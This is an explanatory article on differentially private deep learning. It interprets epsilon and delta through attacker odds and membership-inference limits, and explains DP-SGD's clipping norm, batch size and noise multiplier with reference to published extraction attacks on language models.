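# What epsilon = 1 and delta = 1e-5 mean in differentially private deep learning

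## What a trained network can reveal, and what differential privacy promises

A randomised algorithm satisfies differential privacy (DP) if adding, removing or replacing one record in its input changes the probabilities of the possible outputs only slightly. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006 for databases that publish statistics. Machine learning researchers have since applied it to neural networks, where the input is the training set and the output is the trained model. Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, and delta (δ), a small additional allowance, limit the size of the change. A developer who trains a network on 50,000 records and reports ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5 (0.00001) is claiming a limit on how much anyone who studies the trained network could learn from any one of those records.

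### What ordinary training leaks

Networks trained without differential privacy can leak their training data, sometimes word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed this for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public web pages, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, selected samples to which it assigned suspiciously high probability (for instance, much higher than a second language model did), and checked 1,800 of them against the training data. More than 600 were verbatim copies. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

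Contrary to what many people had assumed, a model can leak training data without overfitting much, that is, without doing much better on its training data than on fresh data. GPT-2 leaked data even though its training loss was only about 10% below its test loss. A model can memorize a few unusual records while retaining almost nothing of the average one. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported extracting more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

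In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 primary care patients. They then prompted it with roughly what an appointment reminder shows: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) copied from that patient's notes. The outputs also revealed diagnoses. Those that mentioned HIV separated patients with HIV from patients without it with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For abortion, the AUROC was 0.91. Some of the copying was harmless, since 36% of the copied tokens were template text. The researchers had also deliberately trained on patients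 with sensitive diagnoses to study something near the worst case.

Other models leak far less. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model on the coded hospital histories of 228,508 patients. They attached a random label, A or B, to each history, which medical knowledge could not predict, and later tested whether the model had retained it. For training patients the AUROC reached 0.549, barely above chance. A model deliberately overfitted to only 1,000 patients scored 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

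These experiments differ in model size, kind of data and attack, so it is hard to say which of these explains their different results. They do suggest that a developer can't easily tell beforehand how much a model will leak. Testing afterwards is also limited, because an attack may miss data that the model has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how probable each passage of *The Da Vinci Code* is under Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and compared the results with a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel were more probable than any of the author's own prose in the later book, which is good evidence of memorisation. Yet 100,000 attempts at each passage would reliably produce only 12.3% of the novel word for word. A better attack might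 extract more.

A developer who uses differential privacy sets a limit on privacy loss before training starts, and the limit covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Three attacks

One kind of attack is *membership inference*, in which the attacker holds a candidate record and guesses whether it was in the training set. Sometimes membership itself is sensitive. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe genetic studies that released only the average frequencies of gene variants among people with a disease. Someone with a sample of a person's DNA could in principle work out whether that person was in the group, and therefore had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust ended public access to the figures.

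In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows part of a record and infers another part. Going from appointment details to HIV status is an example.

In *reconstruction*, the attacker recovers all or part of a record, as with the contact details in GPT-2. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a course reading list, traces the idea to 2003 work by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim on databases in which each person has one secret bit. An attacker who gets accurate enough answers to enough counting questions can recover nearly all the bits. Any release of useful statistics must therefore contain some error to protect people.

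The success rate of any of these attacks means little without a baseline, which is how often the attacker would succeed without seeing the model. For example, someone who guesses that a random patient does not have HIV will nearly always be right, even without the model.

### The definition

Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a survey for practitioners, give the standard form. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

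P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For any event that depends on the trained model, the probability when a given record is in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability when the record is absent, plus δ. Because the condition holds for every pair, it also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the record can't make the event much less likely either.

Here A is the whole training procedure and A(D) is the network it produces from D. The probability P is over the procedure's random choices, such as the starting weights, the examples selected at each step and any noise the developer adds.

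Two datasets are *neighbours* if they differ in one record. Ponomareva and colleagues mostly take this to mean that one dataset has an extra record. Other writers mean that one record is replaced with another, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε. The definition also depends on whether a record is one example or everything that one person contributed.

The definition is general because S can be any set of networks. Suppose an attacker has a procedure for reconstructing a record, and let S contain every network on which it succeeds. If the developer had trained without the record, the procedure would still sometimes succeed, by luck or because the record is predictable. The inequality limits the success rate with the record to e^ε times the rate without it, plus δ. The same reasoning works for attribute inference, and for membership inference if S contains the networks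 on which the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

When ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities are equal, so the model cannot depend on the data and is useless. A larger ε allows the data to influence the model more, but also allows an attacker to infer more about the data.

Differential privacy limits the ratio between probabilities, not just the difference, because a small difference can still allow a complete loss of privacy. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one person's data shifts the probability of any event by at most 1/n, which is tiny for 50,000 people, yet every run exposes someone completely. A limit on the ratio rules this algorithm out, because a person's true record has some chance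 of being published if it is in the data and none if it is not.

The δ term is additive, so it reopens the same loophole slightly, which is why it must be small compared with 1/n. In theory, it permits an algorithm that occasionally publishes a record outright. It also covers a milder failure, in which a somewhat looser limit replaces e^ε. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the methods in common use, including adding Gaussian noise, fail only in the milder way.

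### A promise about the procedure

ε describes the training procedure rather than the finished network. The definition compares two probability distributions over networks, but a training run produces a single set of weights. A private and a non-private procedure could even produce identical weights. Nobody can therefore determine a privacy guarantee by inspecting the weights, just as rolling a six doesn't show whether a die is fair. The guarantee has to come from an analysis of how the developer trained the network. The weak memorisation that Stibbe and colleagues measured is reassuring about the models they tested, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next training run.

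Two properties make the definition practical. The first is *post-processing*, which means that any computation on the output keeps the same ε and δ as long as it does not use the training data again. A developer can compress the network or publish its predictions, and an attacker can analyse the weights for years, without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee does not protect the records from people who already handle the raw data.

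The other is *composition*. If several differentially private algorithms run on the same data, their combined output is still differentially private, and in the simplest bound the ε's and the δ's each add up. Training a network takes many small steps that each use the data, so the privacy budget for the whole run depends on how the privacy loss from each step accumulates. The simple sum usually overstates the total.

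### The attacker who knows everything else

The inequality is easiest to understand as a limit on a very well-informed attacker. This attacker knows the training algorithm and all its settings, has the finished model, and knows 49,999 of the 50,000 records exactly. The attacker doesn't know the last record or the random draws made during training.

Exact statistics don't protect privacy against such a person. Dwork and Roth describe a database in which Mr. X is known to appear. One query asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and another asks how many people not named X have it. Each answer is a total over a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. An attacker who knows everyone else's record needs only the first query. With enough random noise in the answers, subtraction no longer reliably reveals his status.

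A limit that holds for an attacker who knows the other 49,999 records also holds for anyone who knows less, because the better informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and use the same strategy. This can also be shown mathematically. An attacker who is unsure about the other 49,999 records can assign a weight to each possible version of them. The inequality holds for every version separately, so it holds for the weighted average, with the same ε and δ.

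This argument concerns the difference between training with a record and training without it, not how much an attacker's beliefs change. A less informed attacker may well learn more, because they can learn a good deal from the model about the world, and so about the people in it, while someone who already knows nearly all the data has little left to discover. Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare the conclusions an attacker would draw from the output computed with a person's data to those the same attacker would draw if the algorithm had not used that person's data. They prove that a small enough ε keeps the two sets of conclusions close, whatever the attacker believed or knew beforehand. When δ is above zero, this holds with high probability, provided that δ is well below 1/n. Their bound is informative only for small ε. At ε = 1 it exceeds the largest possible distance between two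 sets of beliefs, so interpreting that value requires other tools.

### Learning about a person without that person's data

Differential privacy promises less than the goal that the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977, which was that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that one could not learn without access to it. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, proved that a formal version of this goal is impossible to achieve, and that the problem extends even to people who are not in the database.

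The usual illustration is a medical study. In the version in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011), a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary go up. Mary is worse off because of the study (or perhaps better off, if the finding persuades her to quit). But her premiums would have risen even if she hadn't taken part, because the researchers would have reached the same conclusion from other people's data. Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from Mary's taking part, so it doesn't protect her from harm caused by the finding, such as the higher premiums.

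A network with a very small ε can therefore still support accurate guesses about sensitive facts. If it has learned that a certain medication usually goes with a certain diagnosis, anyone who knows that Mary takes the medication can use the network to guess her diagnosis. The attacker learns something about Mary without learning it from her record. Many people would probably consider this a privacy violation, but differential privacy isn't meant to prevent it. Preventing it would mean not learning the link between the medication and the diagnosis.

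The distinction also matters for interpreting the leaks above. Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same prompts for matched patients whose notes were not in the training data. When the prompt held only a patient's name, basic demographics and a medication list, the average AUROC for sensitive diagnoses was 0.59, a little better than guessing. It was almost as high for the patients outside the training set, so the model was mostly drawing on general patterns. When the prompt included the appointment details, the AUROC for HIV was 0.32 higher for the training patients than for the others because of leakage from their own records.

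The same is true of text. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens correctly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, and for 1.84% of passages from articles dated after that data ended, which it could only have predicted. Differential privacy limits how much training on a record can raise the model's success on that record. It does not prevent correct guesses that the model would have made without the record.

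## What epsilon = 1 and delta = 1e-5 allow an attacker to learn

An ε of 1 limits a ratio between probabilities, but someone whose record is in the training data probably cares more about how sure an attacker can become about that record. Bayes' rule converts the limit on the ratio into a limit on the attacker's certainty. The conversion is simplest using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

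### How far a belief can move

Leave δ aside at first. Take the attacker who knows 49,999 of the 50,000 records and wonders whether one more record was in the training set. Let D be the dataset with that record and D′ the dataset without it. On seeing the trained network o, the attacker updates as follows:

odds after = odds before × P[A(D) = o] / P[A(D′) = o]

Differential privacy keeps the fraction between e^−ε and e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most e, about 2.72. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) expresses the same limit as a probability, calculated by adding ε to the logarithm of the starting odds and converting the result back to a probability.

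An attacker's belief of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) can rise to 73.1% (2.72 to 1) or fall to 26.9%. A suspicion of 1% can rise to 2.7%, one of 10% to 23%, and one of 90% to 96%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also proves the converse, that an algorithm is ε-differentially private if it keeps this attacker within these limits for every dataset, target and starting belief. By the paper's formula, the largest possible shift at ε = 1 is 24.5 percentage points, from 37.8% to 62.2%.

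How much an attacker's gain at ε = 1 matters depends on the initial suspicion. A 1% suspicion can rise to 2.7%, which is still weak, while a 50% suspicion can rise to 73%, which might be enough for someone to act on. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) gives the example of an agency that will not let participation more than double an attacker's odds when taking part does not itself reveal anything about the sensitive fact. A budget of ε = 1 would be too large for that agency. The limit loosens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5, a 10% suspicion can rise to 94%, as the privacy blogger Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*.

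The factor of e limits how much an attacker's odds can change on whether a record is present. The limit for a record's contents, such as whether a patient's record mentions HIV, depends on which datasets count as neighbours. If neighbours differ by replacing a record, the definition compares two versions of the record directly, and the odds again change by a factor of at most e. If neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, getting from one version to the other takes two steps, removing the first and adding the second. Each step allows a factor of e, so the odds can change by a factor of up to e², about 7.4, which can raise a 50% guess to 88%.

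An attacker who doesn't know all of the other 49,999 records faces the same limits only if their beliefs about those records don't depend on the target's record. Pathiraja and Reiter state this assumption and consider it reasonable for cancer status in a large dataset, but doubtful for small datasets or ones in which people's records are related. When it fails, other people's data can shift the attacker's odds beyond those limits. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, therefore compare an attacker's conclusions with and without the target's real record, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith do.

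### Two coins and 3,790 emoji

Survey researchers were using *randomised response*, which gives about as much privacy as epsilon = 1, long before anyone defined differential privacy. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) dates the method to 1965. The people answering the survey add the noise themselves. Suppose a survey asks whether they have taken illegal drugs in the past week. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails.

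A drug user then says yes 75% of the time, and anyone else says yes 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A yes raises a 50% suspicion to 75%, but the respondent can always say the coin determined the answer. The researchers can still estimate the share of drug users. In Ted's example, 400 of 1,000 people say yes. About 500 of the answers are random and contribute about 250 of the yeses, which leaves about 150 yeses among 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

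Randomized response with ε = 1 gives the true answer 73.1% of the time, which makes it slightly stricter than the two-coin version. When δ is zero, the worst that ε = 1 permits is like the developer publishing an answer to the question "was this record in the training set?" that has a 27% chance of being false.

The same ε leaves an attacker much less certain when there are many possible answers. Cyffers imagines a survey about people's favourite emoji, with 3,790 to choose from. In the general form of randomised response, a respondent gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(K − 1 + e^ε), where K is the number of options, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With ε = ln 3, this probability is 75% for K = 2 but only 0.08% for K = 3,790, so 99.92% of the answers to the emoji survey are false. The true answer is still three times as likely as any one false answer, but there are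 now 3,789 false answers.

The emoji survey protects respondents because an attacker starts with little chance of guessing correctly, so the protection weakens if the attacker can rule out some emoji. If the attacker already knows that the answer is one of two emoji, the definition permits a rise from 50% to 75%, as in the yes-or-no survey. Cyffers also calculates that respondents would name their true emoji 75% of the time at an ε of about 9.3. In a yes-or-no survey, the same ε would mean telling the truth 99.99% of the time. The 75% figure makes 9.3 sound less alarming than it should, because the chance of learning someone's emoji has risen from 1 in 3,790 to 3 in 4.

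### Limits on guessing membership

Membership is a yes-or-no question, so a given ε allows an attacker to come closer to certainty about it than about, say, a phone number. The limits follow directly from the definition. If S contains the networks on which the attacker says "this record was in the training set", the probability of landing in S is the attacker's true positive rate (TPR) when the record was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) when it was not. The definition then reads

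TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members.

Swapping the two datasets, and taking the networks on which the attacker says "not in the training set", gives a matching limit on the share of non-members that the attacker correctly clears, the true negative rate (TNR):

TNR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

If members and non-members are equally common, accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR. Adding the two inequalities, with FPR written as 1 − TNR, gives

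accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 this limit is 73.1%. Randomised response reaches it when δ is zero, so no one can prove a lower limit from ε alone. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) dates the formula to 2020 and describes two earlier limits. At ε = 1, the 2018 limit, e^ε/2, is 136%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%, and the 2019 limit is 82%.

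The table applies these limits at δ = 1e-5. Its last column ignores δ and shows the highest belief an attacker can reach from a starting suspicion of 1%.

| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest accuracy | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |
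| 10 | 22,026 | 99.996% | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 8, the formal limit is so weak that it would allow an attack that almost never errs. It still constrains an attacker who must keep false positives rare. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the true positive rate can be at most about 30% for ε = 8 and 0.03% for ε = 1. These limits are worst cases over every algorithm that satisfies the given ε and δ, and noisy training of neural networks has tighter limits than the table shows.

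The δ term hardly affects the accuracy column. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026), which uses the same formula, notes that δ = 1e-5 changes none of its figures at the precision it reports. This is partly a weakness of accuracy as a measure. An algorithm that publishes a given record with probability 1e-5 and otherwise publishes nothing has an ε of zero, and no attacker can guess membership with more than 50.0005% accuracy. Yet when the record is published, everyone knows for certain that it was in the data. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) prefers the ratio of true to false positives, which it considers more robust when false positives are rare. For this algorithm the ratio is infinite, which makes the failure visible.

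Accuracy is also calculated as if half of the candidates were in the training set. When only a small fraction of the people an attacker suspects were in it, a better measure is precision, the share of accusations that are correct. Thudi and colleagues show that a developer with more data than needed can lower the attacker's precision by training on a random selection. Suppose the developer secretly picks the 50,000 training records at random from a pool of 500,000. The attacker then starts out 10% sure that any given person in the pool was selected, and at ε = 1 can become at most 23% sure. This added protection is lost if the attacker learns which records were selected.

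*Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit 𝜖 in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Eibl and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to an attacker who holds both candidate datasets and sees the noisy update at every training step. This assumption is realistic in federated learning, where several data owners train one model together and each sees the updates, but someone who downloads a finished network sees much less.

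### What δ does to these limits

With δ above zero, an attacker's belief can sometimes move further than ε allows. It would be natural to think that this happens with probability δ, so that the limits for ε = 1 fail in one run out of 100,000. Kazan and colleagues warn against this reading, which is common and wrong. They prove something weaker. Choose any failure probability δ′ larger than δ. The limits then hold with probability at least 1 − δ′, for a slightly larger budget

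ε′ = ln((δ′e^ε + δ) / (δ′ − δ))

For ε = 1 and δ = 1e-5, an attacker's belief that starts at 50% stays below 73.4% with probability at least 99.9%, and below 75.8% with probability at least 99.99%. This upper bound approaches 100% as the allowed probability of exceeding it falls toward δ. So a single attack on a single record will almost certainly leave the belief below 73% or only slightly above it, but ε and δ alone don't determine how much the attacker learns in the exceptional cases.

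That depends on the *privacy loss*, the logarithm of the ratio that the attacker uses to update the odds:

L(o) = ln(P[A(D) = o] / P[A(D′) = o])

In *The privacy loss random variable*, Ted describes privacy loss as the actual ε of one particular output. It is a random variable because the output is random. In the two-coin survey it is always ln 3 or −ln 3, so its size always equals ε. Under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, the loss never exceeds ε, but it can when δ is positive. Each output with a loss L above ε then has weight 1 − e^(ε − L), other outputs have weight 0, and the average weight over all outputs must not exceed δ. The weight is close to 0 when the loss is just above ε, and it is 1 when the loss is infinite, which happens when the output identifies the record with certainty.

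In the bad case, δ is the probability that a person's record is exposed with certainty. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* describes δ as the maximal probability of infinite privacy loss. Canonne (2021) notes in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* that an algorithm can publish a fraction δ of the records in full and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Suppose the algorithm publishes each record independently with probability δ. With 50,000 records and δ = 1e-5, it publishes 0.5 records on average, and the chance of publishing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 39%.

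If one person can add at most 1 to a single count, the developer needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 3.73 to achieve exactly ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5, according to Ted in *The magic of Gaussian noise*. The attacker then has to work out which of two bell curves, with centres 1 apart, the noisy count came from. The ratio between the curves' heights is finite at every point, but it rises steadily towards one side without limit, which is why Gaussian noise can't achieve δ = 0.

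*Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for Gaussian tails that yields the exact probability of exceeding the limit. For this count, the ratio exceeds e in about one release in 6,200. That is 16 times as often as one might expect from δ, but most of the excesses are slight and so matter little. A ratio above 4.5, which would raise an even guess to 82%, occurs about once in 40 million releases. A ratio above 7.4 has a probability of less than one in a trillion. In about two-thirds of releases, an even guess ends up between 44% and 58%.

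Sørensen and colleagues also simulated attacks on data protected with Gaussian noise and found that the limits on belief failed several orders of magnitude less often than their theory allows. This is partly because their attacker doesn't know who would replace the target in the dataset. The attacker has to average over many possible replacements, and an extreme ratio for one of them usually disappears in the average. An attacker who knows exactly which two datasets to compare wouldn't have to average.

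Training a network with Gaussian noise takes many such steps and has the same kind of tail. The 39% is therefore what the pair (1, 1e-5) would permit if nothing else were known about the algorithm, not an estimate of what will happen to 50,000 people whose records go into a privately trained model.

### Why δ should be below 1/N

As a rule, δ should be well below 1/N, where N is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that if each record has a probability δ of being fully exposed, the expected number of exposed records is δN, and the rule keeps that number well below one.

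For 50,000 records, 1/N is 2e-5. A δ of 1e-5 is half that, so it meets the rule that δ be less than 1/N, but the worst-case chance of publishing at least one person's record is still 39%. To lower that chance to 1%, the developer would need a δ of about 2e-7. The chance is as high as 39% because 50,000 people are taking the risk at once. For any one of them, 1e-5 may look small enough, since it is a tenth of the lifetime risk of a lightning strike, which *Almost differential privacy* puts at roughly 1e-4.

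The chance of a leak also depends on whether records leak independently or together. Ted describes an algorithm that publishes the entire database with probability δ and otherwise prints 42. On average it too exposes half a record out of 50,000, but the chance of any exposure is 1 in 100,000, compared with 39% when records leak independently. Multiplying δ by N estimates the chance that somebody's data leaks well only if the leaks are independent and the product is small. The product is the expected number of exposed people in either case.

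The theoretical guarantees also differ for one person and for everyone at once. The guarantee from Kazan and colleagues concerns a single target and doesn't depend on the dataset size N. The theorem of Kasiviswanathan and Smith covers everyone in the dataset simultaneously, but it requires δ to be below (1 − e^−ε)²/N. For ε = 1 and 50,000 records, that limit is 8e-6, slightly less than the δ of 1e-5 considered here. A slightly smaller δ wouldn't help much, because the theorem's bound on the failure probability is 4√(Nδ), which exceeds 1 unless δ is below about 1.3e-6.

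With 10 million records, δ = 1e-5 is 100 times 1/N. An algorithm that publishes each record with probability δ would expose about 100 people on average and would almost certainly expose someone. The values of ε and δ alone do not rule out such an algorithm. The risk is much lower if the developer used Gaussian noise. If each of the 10 million people faced the same privacy loss as in the count above, the ratio would exceed e for about 1,600 of them, but the chance that it exceeds 7.4 for even one of them would be around one in a million.

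A developer with 10 million records should still report a smaller δ. With Gaussian noise, this raises ε only slightly and requires no change to the algorithm. The noise that gives ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5 also gives ε of about 1.3 at δ = 1e-7. Each amount of noise has a curve of such (ε, δ) pairs, and Kifer and colleagues argue that looking at just one pair gives a very incomplete picture.

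## How noisy gradient descent works: clipping norm, batch size and noise multiplier

Most developers who train networks privately use *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD). Unlike ordinary training, it limits how far any one example can move the network in a single step and adds enough Gaussian noise to hide a movement of that size. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published the standard version in 2016.

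### One step

An ordinary training step takes a small batch of examples and computes a *gradient* for each one. The gradient has one entry per network parameter, and moving the parameters slightly in the opposite direction reduces the network's error on that example. The step averages the gradients over the batch and moves the parameters in the direction opposite to that average.

With N records, a step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

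1. Include each record in the batch with probability q (the sampling rate), independently of the others. The expected batch size is B = qN.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example in the batch.
3. Multiply each gradient by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A gradient longer than C, the clipping norm, shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. A shorter one stays as it is.
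4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B.
7. Multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the parameters.

In one line, with w for the parameters and ξ for a vector of independent standard normal draws:

w_new = w − (η/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC · ξ ]

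For 50,000 records, a sampling rate of q = 0.01 gives batches of about 500. Training for 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data, then requires a noise multiplier σ of about 3.8 to reach ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5.

DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient separately to limit how much a single record contributes to the average. Ordinary training often uses clipping too, but usually on the average gradient, to keep training stable without limiting any single record's contribution. Clipping each gradient separately is slow. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) report that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training.

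### Why C does not affect ε

Adding a record to the batch changes the sum of clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C. An attacker who knows all the other gradients in the batch, and what the extra record's gradient would be, only needs to look at the noisy sum along the direction of that record's gradient, because the noise in every other direction has the same distribution with or without the record. Along that direction, the attacker has to decide which of two bell curves the value came from, where the centres are at most C apart and both curves have standard deviation σC.

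Measured in units of C, the centres are at most 1 apart and the standard deviation is σ, so the problem is the same as for the noisy count and no longer involves C. If the developer doubles C, a record can move the sum twice as far, but the noise also doubles. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, and the developer can choose C for accuracy alone.

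Dividing by B does not affect the privacy guarantee if B is a fixed number, since it is then post-processing. Some software divides by the number of examples drawn, or by q times the exact size of the dataset, and both change when the dataset gains a record. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this can weaken the guarantee. The extra record slightly changes the scale of the noise, and an attacker can estimate that scale from the many noisy numbers produced by a network with many parameters. In one of their examples, an attacker who misses half of the members can wrongly identify fewer than 20% of non-members as members, while the usual analysis implies at least 40%. They also attacked the implementations of four published methods and measured more leakage than the usual analysis allows. They had to use small datasets, so it is unclear how much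 the problem matters in a large training run. A developer can avoid it by fixing the divisor in advance.

### Choosing C

Setting the clipping norm C too high adds noise without adding signal. For example, if no gradient has a norm above 1, raising C from 1 to 10 makes the noise ten times larger and leaves the gradients unchanged.

If the clipping norm C is too small, clipping distorts the average gradient. For example, if a network has a single parameter and a batch contains nine examples with a gradient of 1 and one with a gradient of −10, the average is −0.1. With C = 1, clipping shrinks the −10 to −1 and the average becomes 0.8, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. This error has the same sign each time, so it doesn't average out over many steps as extra noise would.

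Even so, small values of C tend to work well. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which a wide range of values gave nearly the best accuracy, as long as C was small enough and the developer adjusted the learning rate to match. The paper suggests that reducing the noise may matter more than avoiding the bias.

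C also affects the size of each step, so it interacts with the learning rate η. Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, every clipped gradient has length C. Halving C then halves both the signal and the noise, and doubling η restores the original step, so only the product ηC matters in this range. A developer who lowers C without raising η is training with smaller steps, and may wrongly conclude that clipping made the results worse. De and colleagues avoid this by dividing the clipped gradients and the noise by C, so that C no longer scales the update. They leave C at 1 in all their experiments and tune η and σ.

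Others pick C by looking at the gradients. The tutorial *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training* (ICLR Blogposts) describes the common approach of training once without privacy, recording the gradient lengths, and setting C to clip some of them but not many. In its example, a small network trained on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, about 95% of the gradients are shorter than 32, and the tutorial sets C = 30. It adds that a smaller C can work better. The trial run uses the private data, so the choice of C can itself leak information unless the developer counts the run in the privacy budget. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, searched over values of C from 0.001 to 10, and such a search has the same problem.

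### Automatic and adaptive clipping

One way to avoid the search is to remove C altogether. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, rescale every gradient to a length just under 1, replacing g with

g / (‖g‖ + r)

where r is a small positive constant. This is about as private as ordinary clipping with C = 1, and the developer only has to tune the learning rate.

The disadvantage is that very short gradients, which often come from examples the network already handles well, gain a lot of weight. With r = 0.01, a gradient of length 10 is rescaled to 1.00 and one of length 0.01 to 0.50, which reduces a thousandfold difference to a twofold one. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes a variant called DP-PSAC, which instead multiplies each gradient by C/(‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r)). With C = 1 and the same r,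 the short gradient is rescaled to 0.02 and the long one still to 1.00.

Adaptive methods adjust C during training because gradient lengths change as the network learns. A well-known method moves C towards the median length. At each step it counts the gradients shorter than C, then raises C if they make up less than half of the total and lowers it if they make up more. The count depends on private data, so it also needs noise and uses a little of the privacy budget. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024) prove in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* that tracking a quantile this way leaves a bias much like that of a fixed C, though a suitable schedule for the quantile and the learning rate can reduce it.

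*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets information about gradient lengths without an extra private measurement. It appends a few extra entries to each gradient while keeping the extended vector within length C. The shorter the gradient, the more of these entries it fills, and a gradient that needed clipping fills none. DP-SGD then sums the extended vectors and adds noise as usual. The extra entries of the noisy sum show roughly what share of the gradients falls below each of several lengths, and SlaClip uses these shares to set the next C.

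The privacy guarantee is the same as for plain DP-SGD, because no record can move the extended sum by more than C. The estimate should also be fairly precise, since each extra entry is a total over hundreds of examples and has noise of only σC. Under equal privacy budgets, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting of the main comparison, and it depended less on the starting value of C. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) also avoids extra privacy loss, by adjusting C according to the network's current weights. This is post-processing because the weights are already private.

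It isn't clear how much any of this improves accuracy, since a small fixed C does well with a well-tuned learning rate. But less tuning is still useful, because private training is slow and every trial run on the private data can leak more information.

### Noise in a million parameters

Suppose the network has a million parameters. With σ = 3.8 and a batch of 500, the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 3.8C/500, or 0.0076C. The whole noise vector is about √1,000,000 = 1,000 times as long, or 7.6C. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C, so each step is mostly noise. The average reaches length C only if all 500 gradients are at least C long before clipping and point the same way.

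The network can still learn because the noise spreads evenly over a million directions, and only 0.0076C of it lies along the direction of the average gradient. The noise also partly cancels from one step to the next. Over 10,000 steps it adds up to about 100 times its length in one step, or 760C, while a signal of length C that always pointed the same way would add up to 10,000C. Real gradients shorten and change direction during training, so the signal's actual advantage over the noise is much smaller.

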